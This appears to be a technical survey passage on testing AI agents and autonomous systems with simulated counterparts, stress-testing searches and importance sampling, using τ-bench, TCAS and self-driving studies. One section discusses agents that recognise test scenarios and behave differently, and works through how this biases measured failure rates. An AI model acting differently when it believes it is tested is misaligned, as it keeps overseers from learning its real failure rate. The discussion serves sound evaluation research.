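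In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item. The seller has a minimum price and the buyer a maximum, and in some versions these limits are private. Either agent can accept an offer, reject it or walk away with no gain. The game's rules determine the score, so it doesn't need a database check like τ-bench's. For example, a seller with a minimum of $4,000 who sells for $5,000 gains $1,000.

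The researchers trained a program to predict a counterpart's next move, using about 62,000 games between 13 frontier models that all had the same instructions. They tested it on 91 agents from a university hackathon in December 2025, where 34 teams competed for a $2,000 prize. For each new agent, the program could also use up to 16 of that agent's earlier games.

Its accuracy at predicting whether an agent would accept an offer is measured as the chance that it rates a randomly chosen accepted offer as more acceptable than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the bargaining game, the best version scored 0.67 with no earlier games from the agent and 0.83 with 16. In the negotiation game, it scored 0.81 with none and 0.85 with 16.

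Who the counterpart is therefore seems to matter more in bargaining, where two agents split a sum, than in negotiation, where they haggle over a price. In further support of this, when Shapira and colleagues hid which past decisions belonged to the agent, one version's score fell by 0.05 in bargaining but only by 0.01 in negotiation. A tester who fills a bargaining test with a few well-known models under identical instructions could miss habits that matter, while a negotiation test may need less variety.

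The 91 hackathon agents were less varied than one might expect from their number. Each version that a team submitted counts as a separate agent, and all of them ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or the smaller Flash-Lite. They differed only in their instructions and surrounding code. Trading partners in a real market would also run on different models, so they are probably more diverse and harder to predict.

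Asking a language model directly for the prediction worked less well. Given the same 16 games, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.06 lower than the best program in both games. Testers trying to imitate a particular company's agent by showing a language model a few of that agent's past negotiations would probably face similar difficulties.

### How human customers differ

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 paid participants across all 165 tasks, then compared the participants with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The table shows how the messages of one of these models, GPT-4o, differed from people's.

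| Share of customer messages that | GPT-4o (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| are very short | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| contain polite wording | 49.0 | 15.3 |
| express uncertainty | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| switch to another approach | 19.1 | 8.4 |

The researchers counted these features by matching words and phrases, so the percentages are approximate. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while the models were more likely to politely try something else. The models also tended to give more details at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

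GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks for human customers and a larger share for most general-purpose simulators. It completed a smaller share for four models built specifically to imitate people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions. An agent's success rate with a simulator can therefore be close to its rate with people because the simulator makes mistakes that people don't make.

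The human success rate also has a weakness, because the participants were acting. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failed conversations they examined with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some of the human mistakes are probably realistic, but a person playing a stranger from a written description can also mix up details that a real customer would know. The gap between people and simulators may therefore be smaller in actual service.

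People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as passed. Both the people and the check may be wrong, since the check can reject a valid alternative solution and a customer can overlook a wrong database entry.

Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as customers. They picked 18 retail tasks, three for each possible success rate in five simulated runs: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants the average was 45.2%, a fairly small difference, but the differences were larger at some of the individual rates. People succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks with a simulated rate of 0%, and in only 39.0%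 at those with a rate of 60%.

They conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard. Some of this effect would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulator. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs, and the task would then enter the study as a 0% task. Rerunning the chosen tasks with the simulator would show how much of the difference is real.

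The same study found a difference between groups of Americans that this selection can't explain, because everyone drew from the same tasks. Agents succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% is close to the first group's rate but more than 10 points too high for the second.

It can be hard to make simulators behave more like people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of the model's behaviour became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

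### Whether agents keep their ranking

A simulator that makes every agent look better could still be used to choose between them if it ranks them correctly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this with nine agents that build web apps, games, designs and similar products. Six simulators replayed 351 real sessions, with new agents replacing the original ones. A language model labelled each reaction from the simulated user, and the researchers ranked the agents by approvals minus complaints. They compared this ranking with one from about 1,000 real sessions per agent.

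Nine agents form 36 pairs. Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement they used, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 36.

The best of the six simulators scored 0.67 on agreement with real users' ranking, ordering 30 pairs as they did and reversing 6. It follows a method from *SimulatorArena* (2025), an earlier comparison of simulated and real users in maths tutoring and document writing. Another simulator had the highest overall score, which also counts how closely a simulator's behaviour resembles people's, but it scored only 0.44 on agreement, reversing 10 pairs. The simulator from τ²-bench had the second-lowest agreement.

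These figures are better evidence of users' satisfaction than of the quality of the work. The same language model labelled the reactions in both rankings, so its errors could make the rankings look more alike than they are. The real sessions behind the reference ranking also differed from the ones the simulators replayed.

Individual conversations show how a ranking can go wrong. A user had asked for a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both images, while another supplied only text prompts for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages perfect. In another session, a real user complained that a program's colours weren't updating, whereas the simulated user found the programming mistake and told the agent how to fix it. Simulated users hide differences between agents when they approve missing work, and they can help a weaker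 agent complete a task it would otherwise fail when they supply the fix.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal or an instruction to approve broken work. Three earlier methods for judging simulators each detected five or six of the ten. Their own method detected all ten, but one of its measures gave misleading results for simulated users who stopped too early. The normal simulator wrote more messages than real users do, so cutting its sessions short made them look more realistic.

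Agreement between simulators doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle a user's emotions, ranked models with two different simulators. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. The overall order was similar, but people put some models at the top that were in the middle of both simulated rankings. The human judges seemed to give more weight than the simulators did to wording that put the model and the user on the same side.

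Simulated users are therefore good enough to separate strong agents from weak ones in these settings, but not to decide between close competitors.

### Whole scenarios or component properties

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* questions the use of whole simulated scenarios to judge whether agents will cooperate. Its main target is classic dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither does. The foundation gives several reasons why an agent's choices in such games are hard to interpret:

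- A simple game says little about complex situations, and in a complex one it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- The wording of a game can change a language model's behaviour even if the payoffs stay the same, and the model has probably seen the classic games in training.
- An agent may cooperate only because it isn't skilled enough at pursuing its own goal. It could then stop cooperating as it improves.
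- The agent may recognise the game as a test and behave differently because of it.

If an agent behaves differently in scenarios it recognises as tests, the measured failure rate is biased, and running more scenarios doesn't correct the bias. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the test scenarios, the measured failure rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. Simulated users could contribute to this bias, since an agent may recognise a test when the customer is always polite and never sends a short message.

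The foundation proposes to measure an agent's capabilities and propensities separately. A capability is something the agent can do, such as deceive, and a propensity is how readily it does so. The properties it lists include altruism, spite, keeping commitments, judging whom to trust and resisting exploitation. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks, and separately study how it affects the outcome when agents interact. The foundation expects at least some of these smaller tasks to be harder to recognise as tests.

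Measuring an agent's properties separately is a good way to find out why it fails, and the objections to toy dilemmas are convincing. They apply less to a test like τ-bench, which resembles work that agents already do and checks a booking instead of interpreting a motive. Whole scenarios also reveal effects that separate measurements can miss. A readiness to apologise would look harmless on its own, but Shim and colleagues suspect that it used up steps some agents needed to finish a task for an impatient customer. A list of properties also doesn't provide a failure rate, and estimating one still requires running the agent with a realistic mix of counterparts.

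The foundation accepts that simulations can check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. It works well to run component tests first to find what might go wrong, then whole scenarios to check whether it does.

Live counterparts would avoid the artificial behaviour of simulated ones, but an agent's mistakes would affect real people. An agent with internet access could send unwanted messages or code to someone who never agreed to take part in a test.

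Recruited participants avoid that problem, but they are expensive and their behavior varies from group to group. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then repeating with people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

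## Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Drawing scenarios at random from p(x) takes many runs when failures are rare, so testers use search programs to find failures and importance sampling to estimate how often they occur.

### What ordinary sampling costs

Dividing the standard error after n runs by the failure probability p gives the error as a share of p:

relative standard error = √( (1 − p) / (np) ) ≈ 1 / √(np).

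Here np is the expected number of failures, so the estimate's precision depends on how many failures the test produces. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. The drone in the earlier example failed once in 10,000 encounters, so estimating its failure rate this precisely would require about a million runs.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Showing with this confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

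*An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that fits this rule. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure derived from U.S. road deaths, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

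Proving an improvement takes longer still. *DynnPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites 11 billion miles as the distance needed to show that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers. At a death rate 20% below 1.09 per 100 million miles, about 96 people would die over that distance. This is close to the 100 failures needed for a 10% error, which is roughly the precision needed to detect a 20% difference.

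### Adaptive stress testing

A search program can find failures in far fewer runs if it controls the chance events in a simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail a method of the same name, in which the program chooses a disturbance at every time step, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another pilot's manoeuvre. The simulator then computes how the tested system responds.

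The program learns from two kinds of reward. It gets a large penalty if the simulation ends without a failure, and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) makes this penalty infinite for aircraft. At each step, it also gets the logarithm of its choice's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program gets the highest total reward by finding the most likely path to a failure.

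Suppose a simulated glider can cause a near mid-air collision with either one violent dive, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or three gentle turns, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If everything else is equal, the dive scores ln(0.0001) = −9.2 and the turns score 3 × ln(0.1) = −6.9, so the program selects the turns. Without this log-probability term, it might return the dive or something even less likely. Lee and colleagues point out that a failure is almost always possible in traffic, since an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment.

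The program uses Monte Carlo tree search. It continually estimates the total reward that follows each choice, and it returns most often to the choices that look best while still trying others occasionally. Because parts of an aircraft simulator's state may be hidden from the program, it controls the disturbances indirectly by picking a seed at each step, the number that determines what the simulator's random number generator will produce. Using the same seeds in the same order reproduces the same encounter, so the program can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

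Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, in encounters involving two or three aircraft, and reported the failures to its developers. They also used a differential version, which runs the two systems side by side and searches for likely encounters in which only the new one fails. These encounters would especially concern an airline regulator, because replacing TCAS would make them more dangerous.

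*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars and replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely, with less effort. That comparison is between two searches, so it doesn't show how much either improves on random testing. The paper also leaves more realistic sensor and pedestrian models to further work. This gap is significant because the likelihood of each failure is calculated from the simulator's probabilities.

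### Steering a learned traffic model

A search is easier when it has fewer things to choose. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ProSim, a learned traffic model, to drive the cars around the tested planner. Given a destination for each car, ProSim generates the driving that leads there, including the car's reactions to the planner, so the search picks only the destination.

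The researchers use Bayesian optimisation to choose destinations. After each run, the program records how close the two cars came. It then fits a statistical model that predicts this distance for destinations it hasn't tried, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The next destination should have a small predicted distance, a large uncertainty or both. For example, suppose the model predicts 4 metres, give or take 0.5, for one destination and 5 metres, give or take 3, for another. If the program subtracts twice the uncertainty, it gets 3 and −1, so it tries the second.

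The tested planner had to move into the right-hand lane of a highway with one other car nearby. Mondelli and colleagues ran 75 simulations with each method for each of three starting positions. Their random method spread the destinations evenly over the road ahead of the other car.

| Other car starts | Collisions with random destinations (%) | Collisions with Bayesian optimisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
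| in front | 0 | 16 |
| to the front right | 12 | 35 |
| behind | 3 | 21 |

Over all three positions, the search produced about 54 collisions and random testing about 11. The planner assumed that other cars would keep their speed and stay in their lanes, so it ran into cars that braked ahead of it and collided with a car that overtook from behind and merged into the same lane. These are useful findings from so few runs, although the search's advantage over random testing would probably be larger or smaller with a different planner.

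A destination isn't enough to describe every kind of driver. Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out people who are drunk, distracted or panicking, and that learned models are poor at producing behaviour that is rare in the training data.

### Pedestrians that choose their moment

Counterparts that follow even a simple rule can be more useful than random ones. Chance and colleagues simulated pedestrians beside a straight road while a car drove past at about 20 mph. They counted a test as effective if a pedestrian stepped into a zone just beyond the car's stopping distance, where a real self-driving car could still brake or steer to avoid a collision. The table gives the results for three pedestrians, with 1,000 tests of each behaviour.

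| Pedestrians' behaviour | Effective tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Move at random | 42.7 |
| Walk along the pavement and cross at a random moment | 56.0 |
| Walk along the pavement and cross when the car comes near | 85.5 |
| As above, but only the nearest pedestrian crosses | 71.7 |

Pedestrians who watched for the car produced twice as many effective tests as pedestrians who acted at random. The advantage was slightly larger with a single pedestrian and mostly disappeared with ten or more, because someone was then nearly always in the road.

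An effective test in this study only gives the car an opportunity to fail. The simulated car never braked or turned, so the experiment couldn't show whether directed pedestrians would reveal more faults in a real system. They probably would, since a pedestrian has to leave the pavement before a car can fail to avoid them. But doubling the number of opportunities wouldn't necessarily double the number of faults found.

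### Looking for different failures

A search that rewards only dangerous scenarios may keep returning to the first weakness it finds. Developers learn little from repeated collisions with the same cause, such as late braking, so *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) also rewards variety.

The program divides the range of each scenario parameter into intervals, which splits the space of scenarios into boxes. It tracks how often it has tested each box, how dangerous those tests were, and how closely the danger in neighbouring boxes is related. As long as recent tests keep producing failures, it makes small changes to existing scenarios. When failures become less frequent, it moves to boxes that it has seldom tested or that look dangerous.

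Across five agents, this method produced an average of 56.23% more critical scenarios than earlier search methods. A scenario counts as critical if the agent fails its task or exceeds the permitted number of attempts. Because the baseline wasn't random testing, the figure can't be compared with those for Bayesian optimisation. The scenarios were also more varied, but by measures that Chu and colleagues designed themselves.

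### Keeping the counterparts plausible

Many of the failures a search finds are the counterparts' fault. Lu, Tian and colleagues cite a study in which a search produced 1,109 traffic violations in 240 hours. The researchers inspected them by hand and found that other vehicles had caused all of them. In typical cases of this kind, another car drives into the back of the tested car while it is stationary, or speeds through a red light and hits it at a junction.

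One cause is that many search programs set the other cars' movements before the simulation starts. Lu, Tian and colleagues instead determine these movements during the simulation. Each car obeys traffic lights and may yield, overtake or drive aggressively, but it may not brake in front of the tested car if the gap is less than 30 metres. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the scenarios that worked best, chooses the other settings.

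In tests on the driving software Apollo, the share of violations caused by the tested car was on average 125.21% higher with this method than with four earlier ones. An increase of that size would turn a share of 20% into 45%. The search also took 82% less time to find the first such violation.

The 30-metre rule makes the failures fairer, but it removes some that matter. In slow city traffic, it is normal for a driver to brake 20 metres ahead, and a self-driving car ought to cope. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) say that such a car should tolerate some misbehaviour by others. They add that nobody has a method for completely defining the car's operating conditions, so how much it should tolerate remains vague.

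*Dynasto* (2026) trains one adversarial car on a simulated two-lane highway and rewards it for collisions that a safe-distance check counts as valid. The check accounts for how hard each car can brake, so the adversary has less incentive to make moves that leave the tested car no chance to avoid a collision.

The likelihood term in adaptive stress testing is more gradual than either of these rules. It penalises unusual behaviour without forbidding it, so the search can still choose the violent dive if nothing more likely leads to a failure. This seems better when there are good data on behaviour. Without such data, the probabilities are guesses, and a tester may prefer an explicit rule that others can inspect. Neither approach establishes whether the resulting crashes resemble real ones.

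### Why a count of failures is not a rate

When the other car started to the front right, 35% of the runs with Bayesian optimisation ended in a collision. Suppose real drivers brake in the dangerous way once in 10,000 lane changes, and the planner collides in half of those cases. The collision rate is then 1 in 20,000 lane changes, however many collisions the search finds.

Even the 12% from random destinations doesn't measure how often collisions happen in real traffic. The random method treats every spot on the road ahead as an equally likely destination, but real drivers seldom choose to stop in a clear lane.

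When adaptive stress testing finds a failure, it can report the probability of the exact path that led to it. This probability is a lower limit on the failure rate, but it is usually far too low to be useful because a vast number of slightly different paths can lead to the same failure. For example, if each of 50 steps has a probability of 0.5, the path has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵, yet the system might fail once in 10,000 encounters.

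### Importance sampling

A tester can get a rate from deliberately dangerous scenarios if they come from a known distribution q(x). The expected outcome under the real distribution p(x) is a sum over all scenarios, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

J = Σ f(x) p(x) = Σ f(x) [ p(x) / q(x) ] q(x).

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which each outcome has the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The tester therefore draws n scenarios from q, runs them and calculates

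estimate of J = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

This gives the right answer on average as long as q can produce every scenario in which the agent might fail in real use.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of 1,000 recorded situations, and the tester makes this happen in half of the simulations. Each cut-in has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and every other situation has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In 1,000 runs, the tested car crashes 50 times, always among the 500 cut-ins. The estimate is

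50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The gain in precision follows from how much the result of a single run varies. With importance sampling, a run contributes 0.002 with a probability of 0.05 and otherwise zero. With ordinary sampling, it contributes 1 with a probability of 0.0001. The variances are

importance sampling: 0.05 × 0.002² − 0.0001² = 0.00000019,
ordinary sampling: 0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001.

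The second is about 526 times the first, so ordinary sampling would need about 526,000 runs to get the same standard error as these 1,000 runs, which is about 14% of the estimate.

The speed-up grows as the dangerous situation becomes rarer. If cut-ins occurred once in 10,000 situations and everything else stayed the same, importance sampling would be about 5,260 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The speed-up may therefore be larger in one study than in another only because the failures were rarer.

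### Near-collisions and the risk ratio

Most encounters drawn from Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model would end with the aircraft far apart even if nobody took action. To avoid wasting runs on them, Kochenderfer and colleagues redraw the two miss distances from other distributions and keep everything else the Bayesian network generates.

In one example, 95% of horizontal miss distances are below 500 feet, and the rest are spread evenly up to 3 nautical miles. Vertical miss distances follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 feet, so about 18% of them are below 100 feet. Multiplying the two shares gives about 17% of encounters that would be near mid-air collisions if neither aircraft tried to avoid the other.

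An encounter's weight is the probability density that the network assigns to its miss distances, divided by the density used to draw them. Suppose the network puts 4% of horizontal miss distances below 0.1 nautical miles and 5% of vertical ones below 100 feet. An encounter that misses by 300 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically then has a weight of about 0.01, so it counts as a hundredth of an ordinary encounter.

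Encounters that would have passed safely get much larger weights. With the same invented figures, the horizontal part of the weight averages about 19 for passes wider than 500 feet and 0.035 for closer ones. The test contains relatively few wide passes, and each one that an avoidance system turns into a near-collision counts heavily. The estimate of harm the system causes is therefore less precise than the estimate of harm it fails to prevent.

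Testers often summarise the result as a *risk ratio*. They run the same encounters with and without the avoidance system and divide the two probabilities of a near mid-air collision:

RR₁ = P(near-collision, one aircraft has TCAS) / P(near-collision, neither has it),
RR₂ = P(near-collision, both have TCAS) / P(near-collision, neither has it).

A ratio of 0.125 means that the system cuts the risk by seven-eighths. In the simulations mentioned earlier, TCAS cut the risk by factors of about 8 and 62, which correspond to ratios of about 0.125 and 0.016. The ratio does not show how many near-collisions the system causes. If 1,000 encounters would be near-collisions without the system, the ratio is 0.125 whether the system prevents 875 of them and causes none, or prevents 950 and causes 75 new ones.

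The risk ratio also doesn't show how often near-collisions occur. To estimate that, the tester multiplies the probability of a near-collision per encounter by the number of encounters per flight hour. Kochenderfer and colleagues report 0.021 encounters per flight hour, or one every 48 hours. Their figures of 406,728 encounters and 18.2 million flight hours actually give 0.022, or one every 45 hours. At that rate, a system with a near-collision in 1 of 10,000 encounters would have one about every 450,000 flight hours. The encounter rate is a national average for aircraft with their own transponder codes, so the rate for a particular route or type of flight could be quite different.

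### Testing over whole drives

The aircraft scheme draws only two quantities per encounter from a changed distribution. A drive on a busy highway is harder because dozens of cars each make a decision every second. The weight of the whole drive is the product of one ratio for each decision the tester altered, and this product can vary enormously.

Suppose the tester raises the probability of some manoeuvre from 0.1 to 0.2, and the manoeuvre turns out to have no effect on failures. Each altered decision then multiplies the number of runs needed by

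0.1²/0.2 + 0.9²/0.8 = 1.0625.

Ten altered decisions increase the number of runs by a factor of 1.8, and 200 increase it by a factor of about 184,000.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by altering very few of the background cars' decisions. They start with a naturalistic environment in which each of these cars randomly picks one of 33 manoeuvres every second (a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations). The probabilities come from recordings of highway driving in Michigan in daylight and dry weather.

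In the *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, most cars keep driving this way. At critical moments, the program picks the car that poses the greatest challenge and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All other decisions keep their natural probabilities, so their ratios equal 1 and add nothing to the variation in the weight. The approach assumes that accidents usually involve few vehicles. According to figures that Feng and colleagues cite, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in U.S. traffic in 2018 occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

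The program also has to identify the critical moments. Feng and colleagues use reinforcement learning to estimate how much each possible manoeuvre would challenge the tested car. That car's software is usually secret, so they train on surrogate models of it, which can draw on test results from earlier self-driving cars. A poor surrogate slows the test because the program creates the wrong dangers, but it doesn't bias the estimated failure rate as long as the weights are correct.

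Two driving agents, one based on standard models of driver behaviour and one trained by deep reinforcement learning, drove in both environments. The adversarial environment reached the same accuracy with several orders of magnitude less testing. This is good evidence that the weighting works, but it can't show that the traffic is realistic, because both environments use the same recorded frequencies.

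A second study, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), trained the background cars themselves. Ordinary traffic gives a learning program almost nothing useful to learn from, so the study removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and joined the dangerous moments together. One example of such a moment, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, is another driver running a red light.

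Testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in naturalistic traffic, so a test that would otherwise take 100 million miles would take 1,000 to 100,000 miles. The researchers also drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic around it. This let them test the car's own hardware and software without endangering other drivers.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a safety assessment that uses this method. It combines a test of predefined scenarios with one in which the car drives continuously through traffic. In both tests, the program draws scenarios from the adversarial distribution q(x) instead of the natural distribution p(x). The predefined scenarios make it easy to see which situations a car handles badly, and the continuous drive can produce combinations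 of situations that the test designers did not anticipate.

### When the weighted estimate fails

Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if q leaves out a type of failure. In the cut-in example, a tester could improve the precision further by simulating only cut-ins. Each run would have a weight of 0.001, and the variance would fall by about half. But suppose the car also crashes in 1 of 10,000 situations without a cut-in, perhaps because it misjudges a bend. The true crash rate is then about 2 in 10,000. The estimate would still be about 1 in 10,000 however many runs the tester did, and the standard error would not reflect the missing crashes.

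Including ordinary situations in half of the runs removes this bias, so the average estimate over many tests is correct, but nearly every individual estimate is still far off. With 500 ordinary runs, there is a 95% chance that the second type of crash never appears, and the tester again reports about 1 in 10,000. In the remaining 5% of tests, it usually appears once. That single crash has a weight of 1.998, almost a thousand times that of a crash after a cut-in, and raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000.

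If none of the 500 ordinary situations ends in a crash, then by the rule for clean runs the tester can be 95% confident only that the crash rate in ordinary situations is below 3/500, or 60 in 10,000. The 14% standard error applies to crashes after cut-ins. For failures that q doesn't target, importance sampling is no faster than ordinary sampling.

Long drives can also give a few runs very large weights. Suppose a drive contains ten critical moments, and at each one the program raises the chance of a cut-in from 0.001 to 0.5. About one drive in 1,000 will have no cut-ins, and its weight will be (0.999/0.5)¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the tested car then drifts off the road for an unrelated reason, that crash counts as about 1,000 crashes, and the final estimate may depend almost entirely on it.

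A tester can detect some of these problems by checking how much of the estimate comes from the few largest weights, and by repeating the test with a different q. If the two estimates differ by more than their standard errors can explain, at least one is unreliable. Even if they agree, both distributions may have missed the same failure.

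## Keeping the scenarios independent of the tested agent

Importance weights correct for drawing dangerous scenarios too often, but they can't correct for counterparts that treat one tested agent differently from another, or for scenarios that a tester chose because one agent fails in them.

### What independence requires

Write c_t for the counterparts' actions at step t, σ for the policies that produce them, and h_t for everything the counterparts could have observed before that step. For any two tested agents A and B, independence requires that

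p(x | A is tested) = p(x | B is tested), and
c_t is drawn from σ(c_t | h_t), with the same σ for both.

If A and B have behaved identically so far, the counterparts' next actions must therefore have the same probabilities in both tests. A simulated driver may brake because the tested car has drifted towards its lane. It may not brake because the simulator has revealed a lane change that the car is still planning. (If real drivers can recognise a self-driving car by the sensors on its roof, those sensors belong in h_t.)

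Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately broke this requirement by instructing simulated users to favour a particular agent, excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving it warmer feedback. This was one of ten faults they planted in simulated users. It changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three earlier methods for judging simulators detected it. Their own method detected it because it compares the simulated ranking with one based on real users' reactions.

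They also mixed biased conversations into normal ones and measured how often a normal set scored higher than a mixed one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Share of biased conversations | New method (%) | Best earlier method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 51 |
| 25% | 69 | 54 |
| 50% | 84 | 56 |
| 100% | 99 | 64 |

Few testers would tell a simulated user to favour an agent, so any bias is more likely to be slight and accidental, and even the new method would usually miss it. The method also needs a trustworthy ranking from real users, which testers don't have for a new agent. As a simple precaution, testers can withhold the agent's name from the simulated user, although a language model might still recognise a familiar style.

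### Records that contain an earlier system's effects

The flight paths in Lincoln Laboratory's correlated encounter model are meant to show how aircraft fly when no collision avoidance system intervenes. But the model was built from radar tracks recorded when larger U.S. airliners already had to carry one such system, TCAS, so some of the tracks include climbs and descents that TCAS advised.

Kochenderfer and colleagues left these manoeuvres in the data. They didn't know which aircraft carried TCAS or when a crew was following its advice. Even with that information, they would have had to guess what the aircraft would have done otherwise. Researchers working on earlier models had removed such manoeuvres by hand, but this was impractical for hundreds of thousands of encounters and difficult to check.

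Suppose two aircraft are about to pass 50 feet apart vertically, but one crew follows a TCAS instruction to climb and they pass 600 feet apart. The model is then trained on an encounter with a late climb and a safe miss distance. When it generates a similar encounter, a simulation meant to have no avoidance system already contains an avoidance manoeuvre.

The effect on a test depends on which encounters TCAS resolved. Suppose 100 encounters would have been near-collisions without TCAS, TCAS prevented 20 of them, leaving 80 in the data, and a new system would fail in 10 of the original 100. If the 20 were typical, the new system fails in 8 of the remaining 80. Its risk ratio is still 0.1, but the estimated number of near-collisions is 20% too low. If the 20 were easy cases that any system would resolve, the new system fails in 10 of the 80, and the ratio rises to 0.125. The missing cases distort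 a comparison between the new system and TCAS more seriously, because the data omit cases that TCAS resolved but include all those it didn't.

Kochenderfer and colleagues expected no significant systematic bias. They argued that U.S. crews followed relatively few TCAS instructions and that pilots often see each other and move apart anyway.

The low response rate is a good argument, since an instruction that the crew ignores does not affect the track. However, crews may respond more often when another aircraft is dangerously close, and those encounters matter most to the estimate. The argument about eyesight creates a different problem. If pilots often avoided each other by sight, the tracks include those manoeuvres, but the model is supposed to describe flight without any avoidance. A simulator that adds its own model of visual avoidance would then count some of these manoeuvres twice.

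The defence seems adequate for roughly estimating how much a new system reduces risk, but weak for deciding whether it is better than TCAS. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration was then starting to collect nationwide data on TCAS alerts, and the researchers planned to study whether the data could help remove the traces.

TCAS also influenced which encounters entered the model, because the researchers selected them with a test based on version 6.04a of its alert logic. Write r for the distance between two aircraft, v for the speed at which it is shrinking, and D for a distance threshold. TCAS and the selection test estimate the remaining time as

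TCAS: (r − D²/r) / v,
selection test: (r − D) / v.

Beyond the threshold distance D, the selection test gives a shorter time than TCAS does, so it includes an encounter before TCAS would alert. For example, suppose two low-flying aircraft are 1.3 nautical miles apart and closing at 180 knots, with D = 0.35 nautical miles and a time limit of 20 seconds. TCAS estimates 24 seconds and doesn't alert, while the selection test gives 19 seconds and includes the encounter.

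The test also never excludes the near-collisions that TCAS handles badly, because any near mid-air collision is well inside its smallest limits of 0.35 nautical miles and 750 feet. It excludes only wider passes. A new system that warns crews a full minute ahead might turn one of those safe passes into a dangerous one, and an evaluation built from the remaining encounters would not reveal it. The equivalent European study used much larger thresholds, which reduces this risk.

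Lincoln Laboratory checked the selection test against a sensor that receives TCAS alerts directly. Over 52 days, the sensor picked up 27 alerts that identified both aircraft. Position data existed for both aircraft in 23 of these cases, and the selection test found 20 of those 23. This is good evidence that the model includes the encounters that matter to TCAS, but little evidence about whether it includes those that would matter to a system with different alert rules.

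### One model driving every car

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues showed that a traffic model able to coordinate every car in a scene may cause far more collisions when something else controls the tested car.

Waymo runs a competition for simulated road users with a rule against this kind of coordination. Under the rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, entrants must split their model into one part for the self-driving car and another for everyone else. Write A_t for the car's position at step t, W_t for the positions of all other road users, and c for the map and recorded history. The model must have the form

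p(A₁, …, A_T, W₁, …, W_T | c) = ∏ₜ π(A_t | A_<t, W_<t, c) × p(W_t | A_<t, W_<t, c),

where "<t" means all earlier steps. Both parts receive everything that has happened so far, but neither receives the other's choice for the current step. In statistical terms, the two choices are conditionally independent given the past. Waymo's reason is that the traffic should, in principle, also work with new releases of the car's software.

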